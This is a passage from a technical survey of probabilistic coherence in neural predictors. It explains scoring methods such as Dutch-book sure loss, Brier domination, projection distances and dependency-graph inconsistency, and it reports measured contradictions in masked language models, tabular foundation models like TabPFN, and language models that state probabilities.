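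In practice, people ask a language model reordered questions in words. They might ask how likely a late train is on a rainy morning, and later ask how likely it is that a rainy morning brings a late train. These are different strings of text, and the chain rule does not require the numbers that follow them to match. The model can write 45% after one and 60% after the other while its distribution over strings remains coherent, because the contradiction is in what the strings mean. Young and colleagues likewise treat sensitivity to prompt wording as separate from the inconsistencies they count. Even a model that perfectly minimised log loss on human writing would reproduce the contradictory estimates that people write down.

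Networks that accept any order lose the guarantee. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) describes models that learn to predict any variable from any set of the others, so that the chain rule can be applied in any order. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orders, each giving a way to compute the probability of one full combination of values. These orders use only 5,120 pairings of a variable with a set of known variables, so an error in one pairing changes the probability computed under many orders but not under others. *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy* (2021) reports that its network, ACE, gives different probabilities for the same query depending on the order. Some earlier researchers saw this as an advantage because one can average over the orders as if they were separate models.

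Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in a flexible order, have the same property. *DUEL* (2026) explains that one trained network gives a different distribution over texts for each policy about which blanks to fill first. Each policy produces a valid joint distribution, so *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) cautions against concluding that a masked model has no joint distribution. The model provides no basis for choosing among these distributions.

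### Whether larger networks remove the problem

Contradictions may shrink as networks grow. Larger networks trained on more data usually have a lower excess loss, and they share what they learn between queries, so training on common queries can improve the answers to rare ones. Smaller errors limit the size of the contradictions. If every answer in the train example is within 0.01 of the truth, the direct probability of a late train and the one computed from the two kinds of weather can differ by at most 0.03.

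This argument is good for typical queries but much weaker for a particular rare query. With an excess loss of 0.01, the average error is at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.07, if we weight queries as in training. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 on a single query, the excess loss must fall to 0.0005 if the query has weight 0.1, and to 0.0000005 if it has weight 0.0001. These are worst-case figures, and a network that generalises well may do far better, but we can't determine whether it has from the loss alone.

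Coherence also faces a theoretical obstacle, because exact inference in Bayesian networks, a common kind of graphical model, is so hard that a neural network of practical size probably can't do it in every case. Emerson argues more generally that high-dimensional models must trade off speed, flexibility and coherence, so we should expect fast and flexible models to be incoherent at times. In the neural models of time series that he discusses, every known design lacks coherence, some flexibility or a tractable training objective. But his results concern the hardest cases and don't imply that the contradictions in any given network are large.

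Evidence from trained networks is mixed on whether larger models produce fewer contradictions. Young and colleagues found contradictions in masked models with up to 20 billion parameters. Going from the base to the large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, slightly reduced the conflict in their test but slightly increased it in the test by Sana and colleagues. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the gap between forward and backward models widened with model size. None of these tests included models as large as the largest masked diffusion models, which now have 100 billion parameters according to *From Interface to Inference* (2026).

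A low training loss also limits the error less tightly on a verifier's queries than on the training queries, because a verifier chooses its own. If it asks no query more than ten times as often as training did, the average divergence over its queries is at most ten times the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 then still limits the average error to 0.22. If the verifier concentrates on queries that are a thousand times rarer in training, the same calculation gives no limit.

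## Scoring how far answers are from coherent

A test for coherence gives only a yes or a no, and almost every trained network will fail it. To compare two networks, or to judge whether a contradiction is large enough to matter, we need a number. Researchers have proposed several, and they differ in which contradictions they count as large. To see how they work, suppose a network gives these four answers about events A and B:

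Q(B) = 0.5, Q(A | B) = 0.8, Q(A | not B) = 0.4 and Q(A) = 0.5.

By the law of total probability, the first three answers imply that the probability of A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The direct answer is 0.5, so the set is incoherent.

### The gap in one identity

The simplest score is the residual of an identity, which is the difference between its two sides. Here it is 0.1. Computing it takes only four queries, but its size depends on how we write the identity. We can restore coherence by raising Q(A) by 0.1, lowering Q(A | B) by 0.2 or lowering Q(B) by 0.25, in each case holding the other three answers fixed.

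A difference between probabilities also understates contradictions between small probabilities. If one calculation gives the probability of an accident as 0.0001 and another gives it as 0.01, the residual is only 0.0099, even though the second figure is a hundred times the first. On the log-odds scale, the gap is 4.6, compared with 0.4 between 0.5 and 0.6. The odds-ratio test for two binary variables fits this scale well because its residual is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds ratios. In the earlier example, with ratios of 6 and 3.5, the residual is ln 6 − ln 3.5, or about 0.54.

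Some of the conditions for coherence are inequalities, as *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) points out. For example, the probability of a warm day plus the probability of a rainy day, minus the probability of a day that is both, can't exceed 1. If a network answers 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the total is 1.1. The residual of an inequality is the amount by which the answers break it, here 0.1, or zero if they satisfy it.

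A residual tests only the identity we chose to check. In the three-variable example, every pairwise test has a residual of zero because each pair of variables fits a joint distribution, yet no single joint distribution fits all three.

### What a bettor could win

De Finetti's definition of coherence in terms of bets leads to a score that can combine any number of identities. The score treats each answer as a price at which the network's owner will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of someone who assigns 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. That person will pay 1.1 for the two tickets and get back 1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

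For conditional answers, we use a conditional ticket. A ticket on A given B pays 1 if both happen and nothing if only B happens. If B doesn't happen, the seller refunds the price. With the network's four answers as prices, a bettor can make the four trades below. The numbers are the bettor's gains.

| Trade | A and B | B only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A at 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
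| Sell A given B at 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell A given not B at 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sell 0.4 of a ticket on B at 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bettor gains 0.1 whatever happens, but doubling every trade would double the gain, so the figure means little until we divide it by the size of the bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) considers several ways to do this, from the viewpoints of the gambler, the bookie and a neutral observer. One way to measure size is to add up the most each side could lose on each trade. The total is 1.5 for the bettor and 1.9 for the network's owner, so the sure gain of 0.1 is 6.7% of the first figure, 5.3% of the second and 2.9% of their sum.

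Reason and colleagues fix the scale by giving the owner a starting wealth of 1 and requiring the owner to always have enough money to pay out on every ticket sold. The bettor can trade both before and after learning whether B happened. Let D be the total variation distance between the current prediction and the average of the predictions the model would make after learning whether B happened. They prove that the bettor can guarantee a profit of at most D/(1+D) of the owner's wealth. In the example, D is 0.1, so the owner's guaranteed loss is at most about 9%.

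Sure loss gives little weight to contradictions about rare conditions. Suppose the network gives A and not A a probability of 0.6 each, given B, and gives B itself a probability of 0.001. A bettor who sells both conditional tickets to the network collects 1.2. If B happens, the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.2. Otherwise, the bettor returns the 1.2. To guarantee a gain either way, the bettor must also sell 0.2 of a ticket on B, which brings in only 0.0002. That is the entire sure gain, even though the network's answers given B badly contradict each other. This score could be very misleading for someone who wants to know how a system behaves in a rare emergency.

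### A better score whatever happens

Incoherent answers are also less accurate than they could be. The Brier score of an answer is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a network answers 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not A, one answer scores 0.4² = 0.16 and the other scores 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.52 whether or not A happens. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 dominate this pair, meaning that they score better in both cases, with a total of 0.50.

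Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities for events, some coherent set scores better in every possible case. If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every case. The theorem holds for all continuous proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if it rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually have in mind, as the Brier score and log loss do.

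The proof is geometric. The two answers in the example are the point (0.6, 0.6), and the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent answers form the straight line between the outcomes, where the two numbers sum to 1. The nearest point on that line is (0.5, 0.5). The Brier score is the squared distance from the answers to the actual outcome. By Pythagoras' theorem, whichever outcome occurs, moving to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the score by 0.02, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to the line. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance that they derive from the rule.

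Their theorem covers unconditional probabilities. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes the extension to conditional answers, where an answer counts towards the score only if its condition occurs. For every continuous, bounded proper scoring rule, the answers that avoid domination in this sense are the same ones that avoid a Dutch book. This includes the Brier score but not log loss, which can be infinite.

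In our example, we can use the bettor's trades to improve the answers. We raise the answer that the bettor bought and lower the ones that the bettor sold, in proportion to the size of each trade. Raising Q(A) to 0.546 and lowering Q(A | B) to 0.754, Q(A | not B) to 0.354 and Q(B) to 0.481 makes the four answers coherent (up to rounding). These changes lower the total Brier score by 0.0046 in all four possible cases.

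This guarantee holds only for some coherent replacements. Changing 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 also makes the answers coherent, but it worsens their score to 0.72 if A doesn't happen. The guaranteed improvement is also small compared with what better knowledge could bring. Someone with good reason to answer 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.02 if A happens, while the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.50.

### Distance to the nearest joint distribution

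We can use the geometric argument to define a more general score by measuring how far we must move the answers to make them coherent. Hess and Levine define incoherence as the smallest total difference between the given probabilities and any coherent set. They show that the guaranteed improvement in a proper score is at least this distance, if we measure it with the divergence that matches the scoring rule.

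The choice of divergence can matter a lot. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the distance depends on whether we put the network's answer or the coherent answer first. Suppose we ask for the probability of an accident in two wordings, and the network answers 0.01 and 0.2. Coherent answers must give both wordings the same probability. If we put the network's answers first, the nearest such probability is their average, 0.105. If we put the coherent answer first, we average the log-odds instead and get 0.048.

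Hess and Levine offer a justification for each order. If every answer is the frequency of an event in a separate run of independent trials, putting the given answers first yields the maximum likelihood estimate of the true probabilities. Putting the coherent answers first minimises the extra log loss from using the given answers if the coherent ones were true. The first argument doesn't apply directly to a network, because its answers aren't frequencies from separate experiments.

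For conditional answers, we also have to decide how much each query counts. Wu and colleagues use the network's answer as the first argument of the divergence and average the divergence over a query distribution. The score is the lowest average divergence that any joint distribution can reach, and the joint distribution that reaches it, if one exists, is the coherent projection. They stress that the best joint distribution isn't well defined until we fix the query distribution.

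The four answers about A and B show why. The table gives the probability that the nearest joint distribution assigns to A under three weightings. In each, the remaining weight is split equally among the other three queries.

| Weight on the direct question about A | Probability of A in the nearest joint distribution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.598 | 0.0002 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.0032 |
| 97% | 0.502 | 0.0003 |

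If the direct question is rare, the projection moves the direct answer to about 0.6. If nearly all the queries are the direct question, the projection keeps the direct answer and changes the others. The score drops by a factor of ten or more at either extreme, even though the network's answers don't change. A low score under the training distribution may therefore mean only that one of the questions involved was rare in training. The advantage over sure loss is that an evaluator can choose to give rare conditions more weight.

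The computed distance may overstate the incoherence. Wu and colleagues split this distance into three parts: the disagreement that remains with the best possible joint distribution, the extra disagreement from searching only a restricted family of joint distributions, and the error from using too few queries or an imperfect search. Only the first part measures contradictions among the answers. A small computed distance shows that the answers are close to coherent on the weighted queries, but a large one might only mean that the family was too simple.

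### Probabilistic dependency graphs

A related score also accounts for how much we trust each answer. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2020) introduced a graphical model that can hold contradictory probabilities. Each node is a variable, and each arrow carries a conditional distribution and a number β for our confidence in it. Several arrows can point to the same variable even if their distributions conflict.

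In their example, a visitor to a foreign district thinks guns are illegal with probability 0.95 and "floomps" are illegal with probability 0.1. She then comes to suspect that "floomp" is a local word for a gun, and believes with probability 0.92 that the two have the same legal status. The last two beliefs imply that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, which conflicts with her original 0.95. With a Bayesian network, she would have to drop or change something at once. The dependency graph keeps all three beliefs, so she can measure the conflict and look for its cause.

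To score a candidate joint distribution μ, Richardson and Halpern compare it with every arrow and add up the results:

Inc(μ) = Σ β × E[ D( μ(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x) ) ].

Here p(Y | x) is the distribution on an arrow from X to Y, D is the KL divergence, and E averages over the values x, weighted by their probabilities under μ. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, defines the inconsistency of the graph as the smallest value that any μ can reach.

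Our four answers make a small graph of this kind. With every β equal to 1, the first three answers define a joint distribution in which A has probability 0.6, and the fourth pulls it towards 0.5. The best compromise gives A a probability of 0.55, and the inconsistency is

−2 ln(√(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.4 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.010.

If we trust the direct answer completely, the compromise must keep it at 0.5 and the inconsistency doubles to 0.020, while giving it no confidence brings the inconsistency to 0. Richardson proves that adding an arrow or raising a confidence can never lower the score. This makes sense for a set of beliefs, since new beliefs can't resolve an old conflict, but a network can get a worse score just because we asked it more questions.

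Ordinary training loss is a special case. Richardson shows that if a graph combines a network's predictions with the data, and places infinite confidence in the data, its inconsistency is the average log loss minus the entropy of the labels in the data. Log loss therefore measures how much the network conflicts with the data. To measure how much the network's answers conflict with each other, one can compute the inconsistency of a graph that contains only those answers. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) gives the first algorithm for computing this score and proves that computing it is equivalent to inferring probabilities from the graph.

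The formula's average uses the candidate's own probabilities, so contradictory answers given B count for little if the candidate makes B improbable. The earlier example was a network that gives A and not A a probability of 0.6 each, given B. If the graph contains no answer about B itself, a joint distribution can give B a probability of 0, and the contradiction then adds nothing to the score. Weak compatibility allows the same thing. If the graph includes Q(B) = 0.001, the inconsistency is still only about 0.00004. A fixed query distribution prevents this as long as it gives positive weight to queries conditioned on B and the candidate joint distributions have no zeros.

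### Predictions that change with new data

For predictors such as TabPFN, whose predictions change as their dataset grows, Reason and colleagues propose the incoherence ratio, computed from the model's own outputs. In each round, they draw the next observations from the model's predictions, update the model on them and record the change in its prediction for some target. A coherent model's prediction may change a lot in any one round, but the changes average out to zero.

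The ratio is the squared average movement divided by the variance of the movements. Suppose our network predicts A and then learns whether B happened. Its prediction moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. The movements are +0.3 and −0.1, their average is 0.1 and their variance is 0.04, so the ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. A ratio of 0.25 means that a fifth of the expected squared movement is a systematic drift that the model could have predicted in advance. (For targets with more than two values, a mathematical function called a kernel turns each predicted distribution into a vector, and the movements are differences between vectors.)

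Reason and colleagues also provide a statistical test, in which we bet imaginary money that the next movement will go in the direction of the average so far. If the model is coherent, the bets are fair and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so such growth is good evidence of incoherence. We can stop the test at any time without invalidating it, but a model that passes may still be incoherent.

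Because the ratio ignores scale, movements of +0.003 and −0.001 would also score 0.25. Adding random noise to every update lowers the ratio without removing any of the drift. The ratio also depends on the data the model has seen, the target and the size of the update, so Reason and colleagues use it to rank models only within one problem.

They also test whether the incoherence changes a decision, by replacing the current prediction with the average of the future ones and checking whether the best action stays the same. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action for which the probability of A is above 0.55. It would allow the action based on our network's direct answer of 0.5, but block it based on the average of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, it would allow the action in both cases.

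### How much error a contradiction proves

An incoherent set contains at least one wrong answer, and some of these scores also let us calculate how large the errors must be.

In the odds-ratio example, the logarithms of the two ratios differ by 0.539, and each logarithm is the difference between two log-odds. The true ratios are equal, so the errors in the four log-odds must together account for the whole gap, and at least one error must be a quarter of it or more. At least one answer is therefore off by 0.13 or more in log-odds, which is about 0.02 in probability for the answer of 0.8 and 0.03 for the answer of 0.4. We can't guarantee a larger error from these answers alone, because if we move all four log-odds by a quarter of the gap in the right directions, both ratios become 4.58 and a joint distribution fits.

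The same reasoning works for the law of total probability. Suppose each of the four answers about A and B is off by at most e. The error in Q(A) can add up to e to the gap, and the errors in the two conditional answers can together add up to e more. Because the conditional answers differ by 0.4, the error in Q(B) can add at most 0.4e. The gap is 0.1, so 2.4e must be at least 0.1, and at least one answer must be off by about 0.042 or more.

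A similar bound holds for average error. The true joint distribution is one of the candidates in the search for the nearest one, so the network is at least as far from the truth as it is from the nearest joint distribution. If we put the joint distribution first in the KL divergence and weight the queries as in training, the distance to the nearest joint distribution is a lower limit on the excess log loss. These bounds also apply if the target is a Bayesian posterior, so an evaluator who can't compute the target can still prove that LawZero's proposed Predictor is at least a certain distance from it.

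The real errors can be much larger than these bounds, because errors can cancel. If every answer comes from the same mistaken joint distribution, the errors cancel completely and all of these scores are zero. The scores are also zero if a system gives coherent answers that differ from its internal estimates, so a score of zero is not evidence that the answers are true or honest.

Burns and colleagues, whose work Hess and Levine generalise, read beliefs out of a language model by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and returns a probability q₁ for a statement and q₂ for its negation. Part of the training loss is the squared residual (q₁ + q₂ − 1)². A probe that always returned 0.5 would make this part zero, so the loss has a second part, the square of the smaller probability, which rewards definite answers. The total loss is 0.25 when both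 probabilities are 0.5, and 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. But it is also 0.01 when they are 0.1 and 0.9, so a probe that is wrong about every statement can have the same loss as one that is right about every statement.

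## What has been measured in trained networks

Every masked language model that researchers have tested gave substantially inconsistent conditional probabilities. TabPFN and similar networks, which predict missing entries in tables, also failed most coherence tests, although some of those tests are hard to interpret. Among language models that state probabilities in words, the best came within about two percentage points of coherence on average, in a test that left out very small probabilities.

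### Masked language models

Young and colleagues reported contradictions in masked models in 2023. Sana and colleagues later measured them with a version of the four-cell condition, which they call the rectangle test. Suppose we turn "the train was late" into "the bus was full" one word at a time, changing either "train" or "late" first. At each step, we hide the word we are about to change and take the logarithm of the model's probability for the new word divided by its probability for the old one. The sum of the two logarithms measures how much more or less probable the model makes the final text than the original. In a joint distribution, both orders give the same sum, so any gap between them proves that the model's answers are incoherent.

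Sana and colleagues tested each model on 300 random rectangles. The texts came from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and the replacement words came from the model's 50 most probable predictions.

| Model | Parameters | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.644 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.735 |
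| ModernBERT-base | 150 million | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.000 |

A gap of 0.7 means that the ratio between the two texts' probabilities is twice as large by one route as by the other. At least one of the four logarithms must then be wrong by 0.175 or more, so the model gets at least one ratio between two words' probabilities wrong by a factor of at least 1.19. GPT-2, the control, scores zero by construction.

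The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did no better than the smaller ones, and ModernBERT, a much newer design, did no better than the original BERT. The gaps varied widely from one rectangle to the next, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance. The gaps also tended to be larger when the two words strongly influenced each other. The test uses the model's probabilities directly, so sampling noise isn't a concern. The replacement words were all fairly probable, so the results don't show how large the gaps are for rare words.

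### Networks that predict table entries

TabPFN and its relatives are trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, as LawZero's proposed Predictor would be. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) tested six of these networks by asking about two columns of the same row. In one example, they asked TabPFNv3 to predict a wine's quality rating from every other column except colour. They then asked for the rating if the wine was red and if it was white, and averaged the two predictions, weighting each by the probability the network gave that colour. By the law of total probability, this average should have matched the first prediction, but the two were very different.

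They also tested the chain rule, by predicting the two columns in either order and comparing the resulting joint distributions. A network that passes this test must also pass the first one, since summing the joint probabilities over one column gives the law of total probability. Every network failed both tests on every dataset. The sums are exact for class labels, so sampling noise can't explain those failures. TabFM, a recent release, had the smallest average gap in the first test on five of the ten classification datasets, TabDPT on four, and TabPFNv3 on one. The older TabICLv1 was the least consistent.

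These failures prove that the networks make errors, but not strictly that they are incoherent. To ask about a wine's rating without its colour, Klötergens and colleagues had to delete the colour column from the training table as well. The answers being compared were therefore based on different data, so even an exact Bayesian learner can fail such a test.

For example, suppose a table has two columns, A and B, and a learner starts with two equally likely theories. Under the first, B is always 1, and A is 1 in 80% of rows. Under the second, B is always 0, and A is 1 in 20% of rows. The training table has one row, with A=1 and B=1. If the learner is given only column A, it assigns the first theory a probability of 0.8, so its probability that A is 1 in the next row is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it is also given column B, it assigns the first theory a probability of 1, so it predicts that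 B will be 1 and that A will be 1 with probability 0.80. The test would show a gap of 0.12, although the learner computed both probabilities correctly.

Klötergens and colleagues explain that a stricter test would keep the colours in the training table and hide only the new wine's colour, but these networks can't take such input. (Marking the colour as missing isn't the same as leaving out the column.) They justify their tests by comparison with the true distribution, which doesn't depend on what the training table contains. A perfect predictor would pass both tests, so the size of each failure gives a lower limit on the network's error.

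A test can avoid the problem by adding rows with labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of deleting columns. As rows are added, a coherent network's prediction stays the same on average, which statisticians call the martingale property. In an early check, *Position* (2025), which argues for wider use of these networks, found that the average standard deviation of the predictions fell slightly over the first few added rows and then settled. It counted the initial fall as a violation, but this is weak evidence of incoherence because a coherent model's predictions also become narrower on average as it receives more data.

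In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) gave TabPFN 100 rows of artificial data with a yes-or-no label and extended the table to about 1,100 rows, drawing the new labels from the network's predictions. Every 20 rows, they compared the current prediction with the average of the predictions after one more row. Small differences would have been acceptable for their purposes if the running total of the differences had levelled off, but it kept growing. They don't claim that this proves incoherence, because in tables of more than 1,000 rows the differences were too small to distinguish from numerical error.

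A slightly incoherent predictor can still work well for some tasks that combine its answers. Ng and colleagues used TabPFN to estimate the uncertainty in regression coefficients by repeatedly extending a table in this way, aiming for ranges that would contain the right coefficients 95% of the time. The ranges did so 90% to 100% of the time in 16 linear regression problems and 78% to 100% of the time in 14 classification problems.

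Reason and colleagues measured larger updates, which increased the number of training rows by a quarter. The table gives the median incoherence ratio over three regression datasets and five classification datasets.

| Method | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian updating | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Full Laplace approximation | not tested | 0.004 |
| TabPFN, network only | 0.102 | 0.071 |
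| TabPFN with its usual preprocessing | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.900 | 0.273 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.470 | 0.883 |

A ratio of 0.1 means that systematic drift makes up about 9% of the expected squared movement in the predictions. One or the other version of TabPFN predicted best on seven of the eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation, which approximates the posterior with a bell curve and generally predicted less accurately. TabPFN's software normally rescales and transforms the data, and redoing this after each update changed the ratio by up to a factor of six, with little effect on accuracy.

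Reason and colleagues ran TabPFN on only one random split of each dataset, for 128 rounds, because it required a lot of computation. Their betting test didn't reject coherence for TabPFN in those rounds. But evidence accumulates slowly in this test when each update moves the predictions only a little, so the result doesn't show that TabPFN is coherent.

They got a clearer result from a small transformer trained on artificial curves. The test curves came from the same distribution as the training curves, and exact Bayesian predictions were available for comparison. The transformer's ratio was only 0.013, but the betting test detected incoherence in 99% of 200 tasks, and in none for the exact method. So an amortized predictor can be measurably incoherent even on the kind of data it was trained on.

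In a separate experiment, Reason and colleagues tested whether incoherence affects decisions. Models chose which batch of data to collect next, using two formulas for the value of new information that give the same result if the model is coherent. For a transformer of the same type, the formulas led to different choices in 26% of decisions. For Bayes by Backprop, another approximate method with about the same incoherence ratio, they did so in 80%. A disagreement also raised later log loss about nine times as much for Bayes by Backprop as for the transformer. Across the eight approximate models, the size of this increase depended on the model's accuracy and did not correlate with the incoherence ratio.

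### Language models that state probabilities

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested how well seven language models from six companies followed the law of total probability when they had to infer a fact from evidence, such as whether a news source was reliable. LawZero's Predictor would also average over unobserved explanations, and Potash wanted to know how well existing models could do this without special training.

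In one item, the model estimates the probability that a fictional textile plant will close. It reads the past records and current reports of three news sources, and learns how often careful and careless sources are right. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These probabilities are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. If a model said 0.35 for closure and got the other probabilities right, its answer would differ by 0.2 in log-odds from the 0.307 that the others imply.

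To separate incoherence from sensitivity to wording, Potash asked some items in three ways, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the gaps for one item are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the wording makes some difference, but a contradiction of about 0.4 remains. If they are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, they average to zero, and there may be no lasting contradiction. An average of three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash calculated the persistent gap by subtracting that third from the mean squared average and taking the square root.

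| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent gap | Noise between wordings | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
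| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap is a root mean square over a subset of the items. A few large contradictions can therefore push it above the mean gap, as they do for DeepSeek.)

Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent gap is more than twice as large. Asking the questions again in different words would remove much of GLM's incoherence but less of Gemini's. The persistent gap is clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT, though GPT's is much smaller. For the other three models, the 95% interval includes zero. The intervals are wide because there were only 57 items. The contradictions differed in size and direction from item to item, so a fixed correction to a model's answers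 wouldn't remove them.

In all seven models, the noise was larger than the persistent gap. Both affect the results of a verifier that asks each question only once. Potash tried each wording once per model, so the noise includes both random sampling and the effect of wording. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated identical questions about stock returns, nearly all the answers were the same, which suggests that wording may matter more than sampling. But they tested a different model on a single topic.

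The size of the gap varied widely with the kind of question. When the models had every number they needed and only a short calculation to do, none had a mean gap above 0.055. The largest gaps came from claims that were true only if several linked facts were true, with the evidence described in words such as "usually". For these claims, the mean gap was 0.16 for GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

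Some contradictions came from confusing the effect of an action with the success rate in cases where people had chosen that action. In one item, technicians had charged some batteries slowly and others fast, and the question was how likely a random battery would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek gave the correct probabilities for each production line, which together imply the right answer of 0.605, but its direct answer was 0.6735. That is the success rate of the batteries that had actually been charged slowly, most of which came from the better-performing line. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. The other models did not make this mistake on any of the ten questions of this type.

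A guardrail often has to distinguish probabilities below 1%, but the test provides little evidence about such rare harms. Potash kept only items whose true answers lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and treated any answer below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 0.99 as 0.99. Gemini's mean gap rises from 0.26 to 0.37 when the limits of 0.01 and 0.99 are widened to 0.001 and 0.999.

### Model size, reasoning and a shared conversation

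Size may improve coherence more in language models than it did in the masked models. Claude Opus 5.5 was significantly more coherent than Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company. But this is only one pair, and the other models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

Using more reasoning tokens didn't make answers more coherent in Potash's test. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, while DeepSeek, which used over 30 times as many tokens, came third. Comparing models from different companies proves little, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

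Filbry and colleagues found that switching reasoning on or off affects coherence. They had models play Twenty Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. After each answer, the model gave a probability for every animal on its current list. They compared these probabilities with the ones Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Since both sets of probabilities come from the model, a difference between them means that its estimates are inconsistent with each other, whether or not they are accurate.

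Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged from their own implied probabilities after a few questions. Turning on reasoning substantially reduced the divergence in each of the three models that had a reasoning mode. The best, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. All of Potash's models reasoned, so the two studies are compatible. Some reasoning may be enough to apply Bayes' rule, with little benefit from more.

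Models' answers were also more coherent when all the questions were asked in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues took 30 forecasting scenarios and asked three models for the probabilities of related events. They checked whether equivalent events got the same probability, whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes summed to 1, and whether any event got a higher probability than a broader one that included it. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the violation rate exceeded 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, it fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and about 3% for Gemma. It also fell markedly for Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model without reasoning.

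These figures count violations but don't measure their size. Even a tiny difference between two answers allows a Dutch book, so random variation between conversations could explain some of the failures. In a single conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers and can make later ones consistent with them, even if the first answer was wrong. LawZero's Predictor couldn't do this, because it would keep no memory between queries. A verifier could include earlier answers in each new query, but the resulting probability would be for a different context. The verifier might also need far more answers than would fit in one conversation.

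### Whether consistent answers are more accurate

Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether contradictions between a language model's forecasts can reveal unreliable answers before the outcomes are known (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). They scored models on how well their forecasts of related events fitted together, partly by the profit a trader could make from the contradictions. Models with better consistency scores also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts.

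In Potash's results, too, models with larger mean gaps tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the seven models. Within each model, items with larger gaps also tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT. Depending on the model, the average error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for items with gaps above 0.5 as for items with gaps of at most 0.1. The ratios for GPT (2.2) and Opus (2.7) are uncertain because those models had only two and four items, respectively, with gaps above 0.5.

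Part of this relationship is guaranteed by arithmetic, since a large gap means that at least one answer has a large error. The gap is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which answer is more accurate. Among items with large gaps, the answer calculated by splitting into cases was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all items, the calculated answer was better less than half the time for every model. A verifier that always chose the calculated answer would therefore often replace a better answer with a worse one.

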